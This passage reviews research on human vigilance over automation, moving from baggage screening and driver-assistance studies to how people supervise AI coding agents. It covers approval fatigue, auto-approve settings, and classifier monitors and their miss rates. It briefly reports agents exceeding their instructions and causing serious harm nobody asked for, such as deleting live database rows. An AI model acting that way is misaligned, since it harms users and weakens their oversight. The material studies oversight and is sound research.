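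This can't explain the cruise-control curve, because the same 15 people made all ten drives. It is a bigger concern in the studies of long-term users. Logistics experts who hated the AI planner may have changed jobs before anyone interviewed them, and Tesla drivers who gave up on driver assistance may have stopped posting about it. Beacock and colleagues recruited only people who used chatbots every day, so their sample is unlikely to include many who had quit after an error. The problem is smaller when use is compulsory, but people can still decline to take part in a study.

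At the German university, only 27% of the 1,176 eligible employees answered any of the four surveys, and nearly half of the data was missing. The researchers found no significant differences in age, general trust in technology or several other characteristics between participants with and without missing answers. That is reassuring, but the most important possibility is that some people may have skipped a survey because they had lost trust in the system since the previous one. The researchers could not check this, because those people would look the same in the data as people who were too busy to answer.

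In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and academic staff at a German university three times over about six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%, while participants' confidence that they could verify its answers to harder problems fell. But the three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people left or joined between surveys, so the rise in daily use may partly reflect who chose to answer.

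### Was the trust calibrated?

Researchers can't tell whether people trusted a system too much unless they know how often it failed, and most of the field studies didn't measure this. The German researchers asked staff how reliable the invoice system seemed. They also report that the average time to process an invoice fell from 10.5 days to 2.3, but a fast system can still pay the wrong amount. If the failure rate is unknown, a rise in trust over ten months could be justified or excessive.

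The conclusion that pilots trust Auto-GCAS appropriately is better supported, because the system has a record of saving people. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's own page, credits it with 12 saves involving 13 pilots. That is good evidence that the system is worth having. To judge whether pilots' trust matches its reliability, we would also need to know how often it failed to act when it should have, how often it took over needlessly, and how often pilots expected each to happen.

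Hümmer and colleagues compared people's beliefs about their answers with their results on four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty, which participants could solve with or without ChatGPT. On the hardest problem, 48% of the answers were right, and people's belief that their answers were correct exceeded their accuracy by 35 percentage points. Only those who had used ChatGPT were asked for that belief, so the belief and accuracy figures may describe partly different people. The study also measured confidence in particular answers rather than trust in ChatGPT as a whole. Still, it shows why the engineer should be most careful with difficult migrations, where the agent's help is most welcome and its mistakes may be hardest to recognise.

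## What happens to attention when automation rarely fails?

People can keep checking less after their trust has settled, as those with the imaginary feeding robot did. Psychologists have studied several reasons someone supervising a dependable machine might miss its failures. Attention fades the longer a person watches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and people with other work turn to it when a machine seems to manage by itself. All of this could happen to the engineer in one afternoon. A rest break might help with fading attention but would do little for an engineer busy writing code while the agent runs.

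The evidence comes from airport X-ray screening, laboratory tasks and cars with driver assistance. None of it involves AI agents, and the longest study described here lasted four months.

### Time on task

Researchers call the loss of attention during a long watch the vigilance decrement. In a typical experiment, someone watches a screen for a brief, simple signal that seldom appears. Buser's 2023 dissertation, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports that performance often drops after 15 to 20 minutes. People miss more signals, raise more false alarms and respond more slowly. The rise in both misses and false alarms means a lower *d*′, a measure of how well people can tell a signal from its background.

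There are two main explanations for why attention declines. According to underload theory, monotony lets attention drift. Resource theory is that watching uses up limited mental resources, and harder tasks use them up faster. Buser reports more support for resource theory. If it is right, giving a bored operator extra work would make their attention worse.

Under European Union rules, airport screeners "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images" and must then stop for at least ten minutes, according to *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA. The basis for the 20-minute limit is weak. Buser thinks it probably came from laboratory research on vigilance, but the only source for that is a conversation with an airport security expert.

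Buser and colleagues gave 71 professional screeners an hour of simulated baggage screening on two occasions. One group took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Neither group became worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, and both improved slightly after the first 20 minutes. The group without breaks reported more stress, but CASRA gives low averages for both groups, 1.7 without breaks and 1.4 with them on a scale from 1 to 5. CASRA notes that the screeners knew they were taking a test, and that getting through one such hour doesn't mean they could do so several times a day for months.

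Buser then ran a four-month field study at a European airport. In a quiet room beside the checkpoint, 22 screeners could inspect real baggage for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to the 20-minute rule. The researchers measured catch rates with images of fictional threats that the X-ray machines projected onto real bags. The catch rate fell with time only when screeners were inspecting many images a minute. In an earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez, with sessions of up to 30 minutes, the catch rate likewise fell only among screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute, and the drop was two percentage points.

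These results are better than laboratory research on vigilance would predict, but they may overstate how well screeners stay attentive. Screeners in the field study could stop early if they felt tired, so those still working after 50 minutes may have been the ones who cope best. Buser suggests extending the limit to 30 or 40 minutes rather than an hour.

Over a session, the screeners mostly became less willing to raise an alarm. In the field study, they worked faster and rejected fewer bags over time. Buser concludes that a long session of X-ray screening moves the threshold *c* rather than reducing sensitivity. If the same is true of the engineer, they would find the two-hundredth command of the day as suspicious as the first, but be less inclined to act on the suspicion.

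### Rare targets

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that miss rates in the laboratory have risen from 10% to 30% or 40% when researchers made targets rarer and changed nothing else. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, and decide sooner that there is no target.

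Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people searched when about half the images contained a target and when only 1% to 30% did. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity did not change consistently. Radiologists and security officers did not shift significantly less than novices, so expertise doesn't seem to protect against this effect.

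The true shift may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported bigger shifts than large studies did, which can happen when journals publish mainly striking results. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

Most of the rare targets in this research appeared in 2% to 5% of images, far more often than a good agent fails. In a baggage-screening game, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted these 30 items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so differences in how easy they were to see could explain some of the gap.

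*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites workplace miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners. Those figures reflect everything that makes the two jobs hard, so they can't be used to tell how many misses happen because targets are rare.

Feedback can make the prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. If targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. In one set of experiments they describe, novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells, and their thresholds shifted reliably only with feedback. This complicates supervising an agent, because students needed feedback to become warier of a language model that had misled them, but an engineer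 who is told that each of 1,000 changes was sound may become less inclined to question the next one.

Transportation security officers, who screen baggage at US airports, show the prevalence effect too. Wolfe and colleagues tried to counteract it by giving searchers a short burst of searches with common targets and feedback on every decision, then returning them to rare targets without feedback. Caruso and colleagues, citing a laboratory study and the study of officers, report that the burst made people more likely to report a target and that this carried over into the later searches.

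In the laboratory study, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only the burst helped people find more of the rare targets, and that it also increased false alarms. It therefore seems to have moved people's threshold for reporting a target back rather than improved their ability to see one. A benefit that lasts into the next block of images might not last a working week.

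### Attention to other tasks

Airport screeners have only one job while they are at the screen, but the engineer also has code to write and messages to answer, and may look elsewhere. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that this kind of complacency makes people miss failures.

Forty people took part in two experiments with a simple flight simulator. In the main task, they kept a moving target centred with a joystick, managed the fuel in several tanks and supervised an automatic system that monitored four gauges. The automation normally detected and corrected gauge faults, but when it failed to, the person had to notice the fault and press a key. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

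*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on the experiment, covers 24 participants, who each completed twelve ten-minute blocks over four sessions. Each block contained 16 faults. The automation caught 14 of them (87.5%) when its reliability was high and 9 (56.25%) when it was low, leaving two or seven for the participant. Participants had ten seconds to catch a fault before the gauge reset itself. The researchers had told them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed.

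People whose automation varied in reliability caught more than 80% of its failures after the fourth block, while those whose automation had constant reliability kept catching far fewer. The gap was already significant in the second block, which fits the 1993 paper's finding that complacency set in after about 20 minutes. In the last two blocks, the researchers switched the automation off without warning, leaving all 16 faults to the person. The constant-reliability group then improved but still didn't catch up with the other group.

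Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the automation caught 87.5% or 56.25% of faults. Rarity alone therefore can't explain the result, because people with the worse system had more than three times as many failures to find. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that people form an opinion of a machine that always behaves the same way and then stop re-examining that opinion.

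Fatigue can't be the whole explanation either. When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. They missed failures when they also had to attend to the joystick and the fuel tanks. Like the constant automation, the engineer's agent has behaved the same way for six months, and the engineer has plenty of other work.

### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

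Participants spent two hours in total in the flight simulator. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have filmed drivers for a month at a time. In one project, volunteers used a 2017 Volvo S90 as their own car. Its Pilot Assist system controls speed and following distance and keeps the car in its lane, but the driver must keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road.

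IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) covered ten drivers who used Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month. Over that month, they became more than 3 times as likely to be disengaged and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS had first reported that the likelihood of disengagement more than doubled, but it revised the figures after finding mistakes in the video labelling and having all the Volvo footage relabelled.

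The same drivers showed no such change with adaptive cruise control alone, which leaves the steering to the driver. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) found in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* that drivers using only cruise control were about as engaged as when driving by hand, or more so. Having to steer may have kept them attentive, though few of them used cruise control alone once they knew Pilot Assist.

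In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues extended the study to 29 drivers. Group A was the original ten, so the study is only partly a replication. Group B drove after a software update that kept the automatic steering active on more stretches of road. Group C drove after a further update that made the warnings more insistent. The table shows the share of motorway driving time that each group spent on visual-manual distractions, such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

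| | Weeks 1–2, driving by hand | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, driving by hand | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, as if they were monitoring the system. In the next two weeks, they were more distracted with it. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start, and this hardly changed.

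These percentages are based on little driving. In the second fortnight, the analysed footage contained one hour of driving with Pilot Assist from group A and 36 minutes from group B, so a single long distraction by one driver could have noticeably changed the results. Group A's rise in total distraction was not statistically significant, although its rise in hands-off driving was.

The researchers recruited Group C's members for their high motorway mileage. The group's training emphasized the system's benefits, while the other groups heard more about its limits. Group C also used Pilot Assist far more than the others. Any of these differences, or the updates, could explain why its members relaxed so soon. An engineer who first hears about an agent from an enthusiastic colleague might likewise skip the careful first two weeks.

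### How drivers learned to satisfy Tesla's reminders

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with reminders. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 people new to partial driving automation responded over a month to the reminders from Autopilot in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. Autopilot judged attention with a sensor in the steering wheel that registers turning force. If it detected none for a while, the screen displayed an icon of two hands on a wheel with a flashing blue light. If the driver still did nothing, the car beeped, then slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

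The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that between the first week and the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations to the louder warnings fell by 64%.

The video suggests that the drivers became less attentive, although the escalations alone would suggest the opposite. As the month went on, drivers spent more of the time during alerts, and in the ten seconds before and after them, looking away from the road, doing other things and keeping both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner after an alert stopped.

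Drivers had learned that they could cancel the car's first reminder without looking at the road, by nudging the wheel slightly, tapping the indicator stalk or turning a dial. They had also learned how long they had before the beeping started, so they could read a message, nudge the wheel when the blue light flashed and go back to the message. Mueller and colleagues call these intervals "windows of opportunity".

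The alerts are a poor measure of attention. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. The detailed analysis also covered only the time around alerts, so it doesn't show how attentive drivers were at other times. The threat of losing Autopilot did not deter everyone, since one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

It is unclear how dangerous the new habits were. IIHS notes that crash risk grows with the length of a lapse, and the drivers had begun responding to alerts more quickly. But if short lapses become frequent enough, the moments of attention between them may be of little use.

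Engineers can similarly learn to click through approval prompts without reading them, because a prompt registers only the click, just as the car registers only a nudge of the steering wheel.

### Error or sensible use of attention?

Checking a reliable machine less can be the right decision, so a fall in checking doesn't prove complacency. The prevalence effect is a good example. Suppose the engineer sees something slightly odd in a change, and that this sign is *R* times as likely to appear in a faulty change as in a sound one. Before reading the change, the odds that it was faulty were *p*/(1 − *p*), and the sign multiplies those odds by *R*. If stopping a sound change costs *F* and letting a faulty one through costs *L*, the engineer should stop the change when

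*R* > (1 − *p*)/*p* × *F*/*L*.

Suppose misses and false alarms matter equally, as they might in a laboratory task. If half of all changes are faulty, any sign that points towards a fault is enough to call a change faulty. If only 2% are faulty, *R* has to exceed 49, so people in such a task are right to demand more evidence when faults are rare.

A high threshold for stopping a change is wrong when missing a fault would cost far more than a needless check. Suppose 1 migration in 1,000 is faulty, a fault would cost $200,000, and stopping a sound migration for a second look costs $20. *R* then only has to exceed 0.1, so the engineer should stop almost any migration that lacks positive evidence of being sound. For a settings change with the same fault rate and stopping cost but a possible loss of $2,000, *R* has to exceed 10. An engineer who applies the higher threshold to both because faults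 are rare in both will let through too many bad migrations.

The flight-simulator experiment is harder to judge. The researchers didn't tell participants how much a missed fault mattered compared with a badly steered target, so there is no correct amount of checking to compare them with. They even told participants to focus on the steering and the fuel. But if the constant group had used the attention it saved well, it should have done better at those tasks, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference. With only 24 people, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but the result still suggests that the group was wrong to check so little.

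The Volvo drivers also seem to have relaxed sooner than their experience with the system justified. The footage from the first fortnight contains 1.6 hours of Pilot Assist from group A, or about ten minutes per driver. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a failure-free record that short can't show that serious failures are rare. The drivers had other grounds for confidence, including a training session and the fact that a large manufacturer sells the car, but they already had these when they were still watching closely.

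How people use the attention they save also matters, as does who is harmed by a mistake. Eating at the wheel benefits the driver, but a crash may injure somebody else. The engineer gets home earlier by skimming, but the company loses the orders when a mistake is missed. In both cases, checking less could be reasonable for the person but bad for everyone affected.

When someone who supervises an agent checks less of its work, a researcher could look at which checks they dropped to tell whether this was an error or good judgement. Suppose an engineer has time to read five of the day's ten changes, of which two are migrations and eight are settings changes. Also suppose that 1 change in 1,000 is faulty, a faulty migration costs $200,000, a faulty settings change costs $2,000, and reading catches half of the faults. Reading a migration then saves $100 on average, and reading a settings change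 saves $1. Choosing five changes at random would save $104 on average. The sensible choice, reading both migrations and three settings changes, would save $203 for the same number of checks.

Another test is whether operators return to checking when the risk rises, such as after a model update or when the agent begins an unfamiliar kind of task. Operators who had sensibly cut back would start checking again, while those who had stopped thinking about the agent would carry on as before or recover only partly, as the constant group did when its automation failed altogether.

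Researchers could also offer a substantial reward for each fault caught. A much higher catch rate would mean that operators had been choosing to look elsewhere, and researchers could then ask whether that choice was a good one. If the rate barely changed, operators had reached a limit of human attention, and neither rewards nor reprimands would help much. Finally, researchers could ask operators to predict their own catch rate, since anyone who had knowingly accepted lower accuracy to save time should expect to miss some faults. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most of the programmers who missed silent defects were confident that their code was right, which suggests that they hadn't knowingly accepted lower accuracy.

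### From cars and baggage to AI agents

The time available to react differs greatly between these settings. Someone watching gauges in the flight simulator had ten seconds, and a driver may have less. An approval prompt stays open until the engineer answers it, and the record of a finished change remains in the log.

The vigilance decrement matters less for approvals than it might seem, because an approval prompt stays on the screen until the engineer responds. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance experiments use signals that soon vanish, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An engineer whose mind wanders for a minute can likewise read the command again. The decrement should matter more when an agent runs under auto-approve and the engineer watches its actions scroll past, since a harmful command may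 have run before the engineer notices it.

The airport studies suggest that pace matters as well as duration. An engineer who spends five minutes on each of ten changes works far more slowly than a screener who handles more than five images a minute. One who gets through forty prompts in ten minutes is much closer to the screener's pace, and that pace is probably a bigger risk than the length of the session.

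The prevalence effect probably carries over to approvals and to reviews of finished work. It appears in trained professionals and in people who can take their time over an image, and agents' serious errors are rarer than almost any target in the experiments. Its strength is uncertain, because finding a fault in a migration takes reasoning about what the code will do, whereas finding a knife in a picture of a bag mostly takes seeing it. Most engineers also don't learn right away whether each approval was correct, which should weaken the effect unless they take the absence of complaints as confirmation.

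The pull of other work seems the most likely to carry over to AI agents, because people give work to agents so that they can do something else. Unlike drivers, who are supposed to keep watching the road, the engineer isn't expected to watch the agent all day. The engineer might therefore start on the first day with the reduced attention that groups A and B took two weeks to reach.

Having hours to react makes this safer only if the engineer checks in time. Suppose the shop keeps a backup for 24 hours and restoring it takes two. The engineer can then ignore the agent for most of a day without permanent harm, as long as they check each change thoroughly within 22 hours. If the agent emails customers, the engineer has no such period, because nobody can recall the messages.

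A long deadline also removes the pressure to check at all. A driver soon notices the car drifting out of its lane, from the view ahead or the sound of the tyres, but a database table that has lost a few hundred old orders looks the same as it did the day before. The backup that could restore them then expires without warning.

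## How do people supervise AI agents as they gain experience?

None of the attention studies involved AI agents. Companies that sell agents have the best records of how people supervise them, because their software can log every approval and interruption. Much of the evidence on how supervision changes with experience therefore comes from these companies, especially from Anthropic and its coding agent, Claude Code.

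### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026 and compares Claude Code users by number of sessions. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which lets Claude work without asking for approval, about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

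Anthropic found that more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Among the company's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. This fall doesn't contradict the 5% and 9% figures, because those compare less and more experienced customers, while the staff figure follows a whole workforce over months in which the agent improved. Stepping in less often may be the right response to a better agent, but the doubling alone doesn't show how often the agent still fails. It could be a rise from 20% to 40%, which would leave most hard tasks failing, or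 from 45% to 90%, which would leave few failing. Claude also judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded.

Anthropic concludes that users keep supervising agents as they gain experience, but change how they do it. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, an engineer who has switched to auto-approve by the sixth month may be supervising as well as they did in the first week.

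Most turns are short enough to watch closely, since the median lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest 1 in 1,000 grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Hardly anyone could watch closely for that long, if Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective visual attention is about right.

### Other explanations for the same figures

Part of the rise in auto-approval may come from the software's default setting. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the default. Anthropic acknowledges that people who wanted auto-approve from the start would have counted as manual approvers until they found the setting. It has since reversed the default on several plans, so people who start now may auto-approve from their first day without trusting the agent any more than earlier newcomers did.

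Switching to auto-approve can also raise the interruption rate by itself. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they auto-approve, and these rates never change. If the share of sessions they auto-approve grows from 20% to 40%, their overall interruption rate would rise from 5% to 9%. A smaller gap between the two rates would explain only part of that rise. So more interruptions don't show that a user has become better at noticing trouble.

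Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, on which the agent needs more correction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the estimated market value of the average session's task rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. Over the same period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the share spent deploying, configuring or running software rose from 14% to 21%. These are trends across all users, so they don't show that any one person's tasks became harder.

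Careful users may also have stopped using the agent. The curves for auto-approval and interruptions cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a user had to average about five a day, including weekends. Such heavy users may have been permissive from the start.

The share of users who auto-approve can rise with experience even if nobody changes their behaviour, because users who approve each action manually may be more likely to quit. Suppose 80 of 100 newcomers approve manually and 20 auto-approve. If 50 of the manual approvers quit before their 750th session and all the auto-approvers stay, the share of auto-approvers rises from 20% to 40%. Anthropic could rule this out by following the same people from their first session to their 750th, but its published curves average whoever is present at each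 level of experience.

### What interruptions are for

People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than spotting a danger. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group (32%), users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had what they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves.

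Developers give similar reasons for interrupting agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who had used coding agents for a median of 12 months. Respondents most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. The interruption rate therefore mostly measures how much steering an agent needs, and may be a poor measure of how many dangerous actions its user would stop.

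*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers outside the company, found no rise in interruptions over time. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and that rate stayed stable while the share of sessions in which the agent wrote over 99% of the committed code grew from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

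They still objected to what the agent had done after about 46% of prompts, for instance by correcting it or reporting a failure, and they did so about as often when the agent wrote nearly everything. But these objections come only after the agent's turn is over, which is soon enough to fix a badly written function but too late to stop the agent from deleting a table. The logs also come from early adopters, and Baumann and colleagues report the trend over calendar time rather than by each person's experience, so the trend does not directly refute Anthropic's curve.

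### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading approval prompts closely after seeing many of them. It may help explain the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code users in August 2026. The rate had risen from 93% in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, though the agent and its users changed in the meantime.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic treats the contrast as a sign that people think about plans but approve prompts without much thought. The rejections do show that users are willing to say no. But users may reject a sound plan because they would like the work done differently, while a request to run the tests gives them little to disagree with.

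But an attentive reviewer can have an even higher approval rate. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a mode in which a second AI agent reviews risky requests in the user's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests inside OpenAI. In a separate test on invented cases of an agent exceeding its instructions, it blocked 90.3%.

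People's own accounts are better evidence of fatigue. Of 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% said they had become less careful with prompts over time. When asked how they handled prompts, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. The true rate of carelessness is probably higher, since few people like to admit carelessness. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

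Many users go further and stop the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (text instructions to the computer) run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command. Another 43% allow any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. At some point, 62% had bypassed permissions altogether or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands.

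OpenAI has seen the same habits among its own Codex users. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority allowed every command that begins with "python", and they describe others switching to a mode with no restrictions to avoid approval prompts.

Such a rule can outlast the reason for it. Suppose the engineer lets the agent run Python without approval in January so that it can run a harmless script that checks settings. In June the agent writes a Python script that rebuilds the orders table, and no approval prompt appears. The engineer still believes they approve every risky action, and the log shows no sudden change in their habits.

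### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic directly tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered.

Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then tested auto mode, which uses an AI classifier to decide which of Claude's actions to block, on the same commands.

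The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Sampling error alone puts the true rate between about 12% and 16%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed six that a tester had refused. It therefore blocked 137 of the commands that testers refused and allowed 110 of those they approved.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
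|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it let through, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps the commands it let through also looked more innocent to people.

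Testers refused the dangerous prompt about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

### What the catch rate of 13.6% means

The testers had nothing to lose, since a command that wipes a disk does little damage in a test environment. A tester who understood the command might have approved it for that reason. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of working professionals said they were more willing to grant a permission when the agent ran in a controlled or isolated environment. The experiment can't distinguish people who missed the danger from people who saw it and didn't care. The engineer, who would have to explain a missing orders table, might be much better at rejecting dangerous commands.

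Other features of the design tend instead to make people seem better at catching an agent's mistakes than they are in everyday use. People who know someone is assessing them may take more care than usual, and an agent's real mistakes are often subtler than a clearly dangerous command.

The fall from 17% to 5% is also weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. People who approve prompts without reading them get through more in an hour, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether it timed the swap at random.

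Even if fatigue caused the whole drop, it happened within one session. After answering 50 prompts by lunchtime, the engineer may come back fresh the next morning, or each day's habit may carry over into the next. An experiment with one session per person can't show which happens, so the 5% can't be used to estimate the engineer's catch rate after six months.

In other tests people stopped a far larger share of bad requests.

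| Study | Who decided | Share of requests that were bad | Share of bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Volunteers | 50% | 45% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, approving each action | 34 people outside software | 39% | 60% |
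| scalex.dev | Players of a browser game | About 34% | About 66% |

Players of the game on scalex.dev missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, even though they were racing a clock. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of commands that the company considered clearly dangerous. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but skill is unlikely to explain the difference, and the pattern fits the prevalence effect found in baggage screening. The players knew they were looking for threats, while the testers thought they were there to code, which is closer to the engineer's situation.

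### How far to trust the comparison with the classifier

The experiment appeared in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default. Anthropic built the classifier, commissioned the study and had a commercial reason to show that approval prompts work badly. Anthropic does not explain how it chose the dangerous commands. If they came from the kinds of action the classifier targets, such as deleting data or sending it outside the company, the test favoured the classifier. The result also doesn't include how many safe commands each side would have refused.

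Anthropic was more cautious in its earlier post, warning that anyone who already reviewed every action carefully might be worse off with auto mode. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases from Anthropic's own records in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to about 30%. The classifier also needlessly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier afterwards, so its current miss rate may be lower.

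Anthropic also compared the two methods in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review and had an AI model grade each one for harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Those percentages depend on how many sessions the system flags. Suppose six in every 10,000 sessions cause serious harm under either method, and the system flags all six. If it flags 95 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 250 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, the harm rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, although both methods are equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done different work. The result agrees with the experiment, but neither shows how much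 auto mode reduces harm overall.

In a personal blog post about the article, the developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant requests for confirmation do not produce safe behaviour. Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wanted independent confirmation of the company's claims about resisting instructions that attackers hide in files or web pages.

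The 89% also covers only one kind of failure. The classifier checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. If an engineer requests a migration and a mistake in its code drops 200 old orders, the migration may still look authorised. Edits to files inside the project skip the classifier. Most of the silent defects that programmers missed in the "Looks Fine to Me" study would therefore fall outside what the classifier checks, and someone still has to find them.

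Despite these weaknesses, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is hard to explain by the experiment's design alone. Even if people with something at stake caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half. The experiment is good evidence that routine approval prompts protect people poorly against rare, clearly dangerous commands, but much weaker evidence about how any particular person's vigilance changes over time.

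### Better calibrated, or only more permissive?

Better calibration would mean relaxing only where the agent has proved reliable or little is at stake, rather than everywhere.

Developers say they supervise selectively. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. Eleven of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in, preferred to hear from the agent at key milestones. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for example by treating passed tests as proof that code was correct. That saves a lot of reading, but it misses defects the tests don't cover.

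The survey by Wu and colleagues gives more reason for doubt. Developers said they allowed agents the most independence in testing and documentation and the least in planning and security, which seems sensible. But the type of activity explained only 2.1% of the variation in how much independence they allowed, while developers' general tendency to allow more or less independence explained 27.6%. Most of the remaining variation could reflect either judgements about particular tasks or inconsistent answers.

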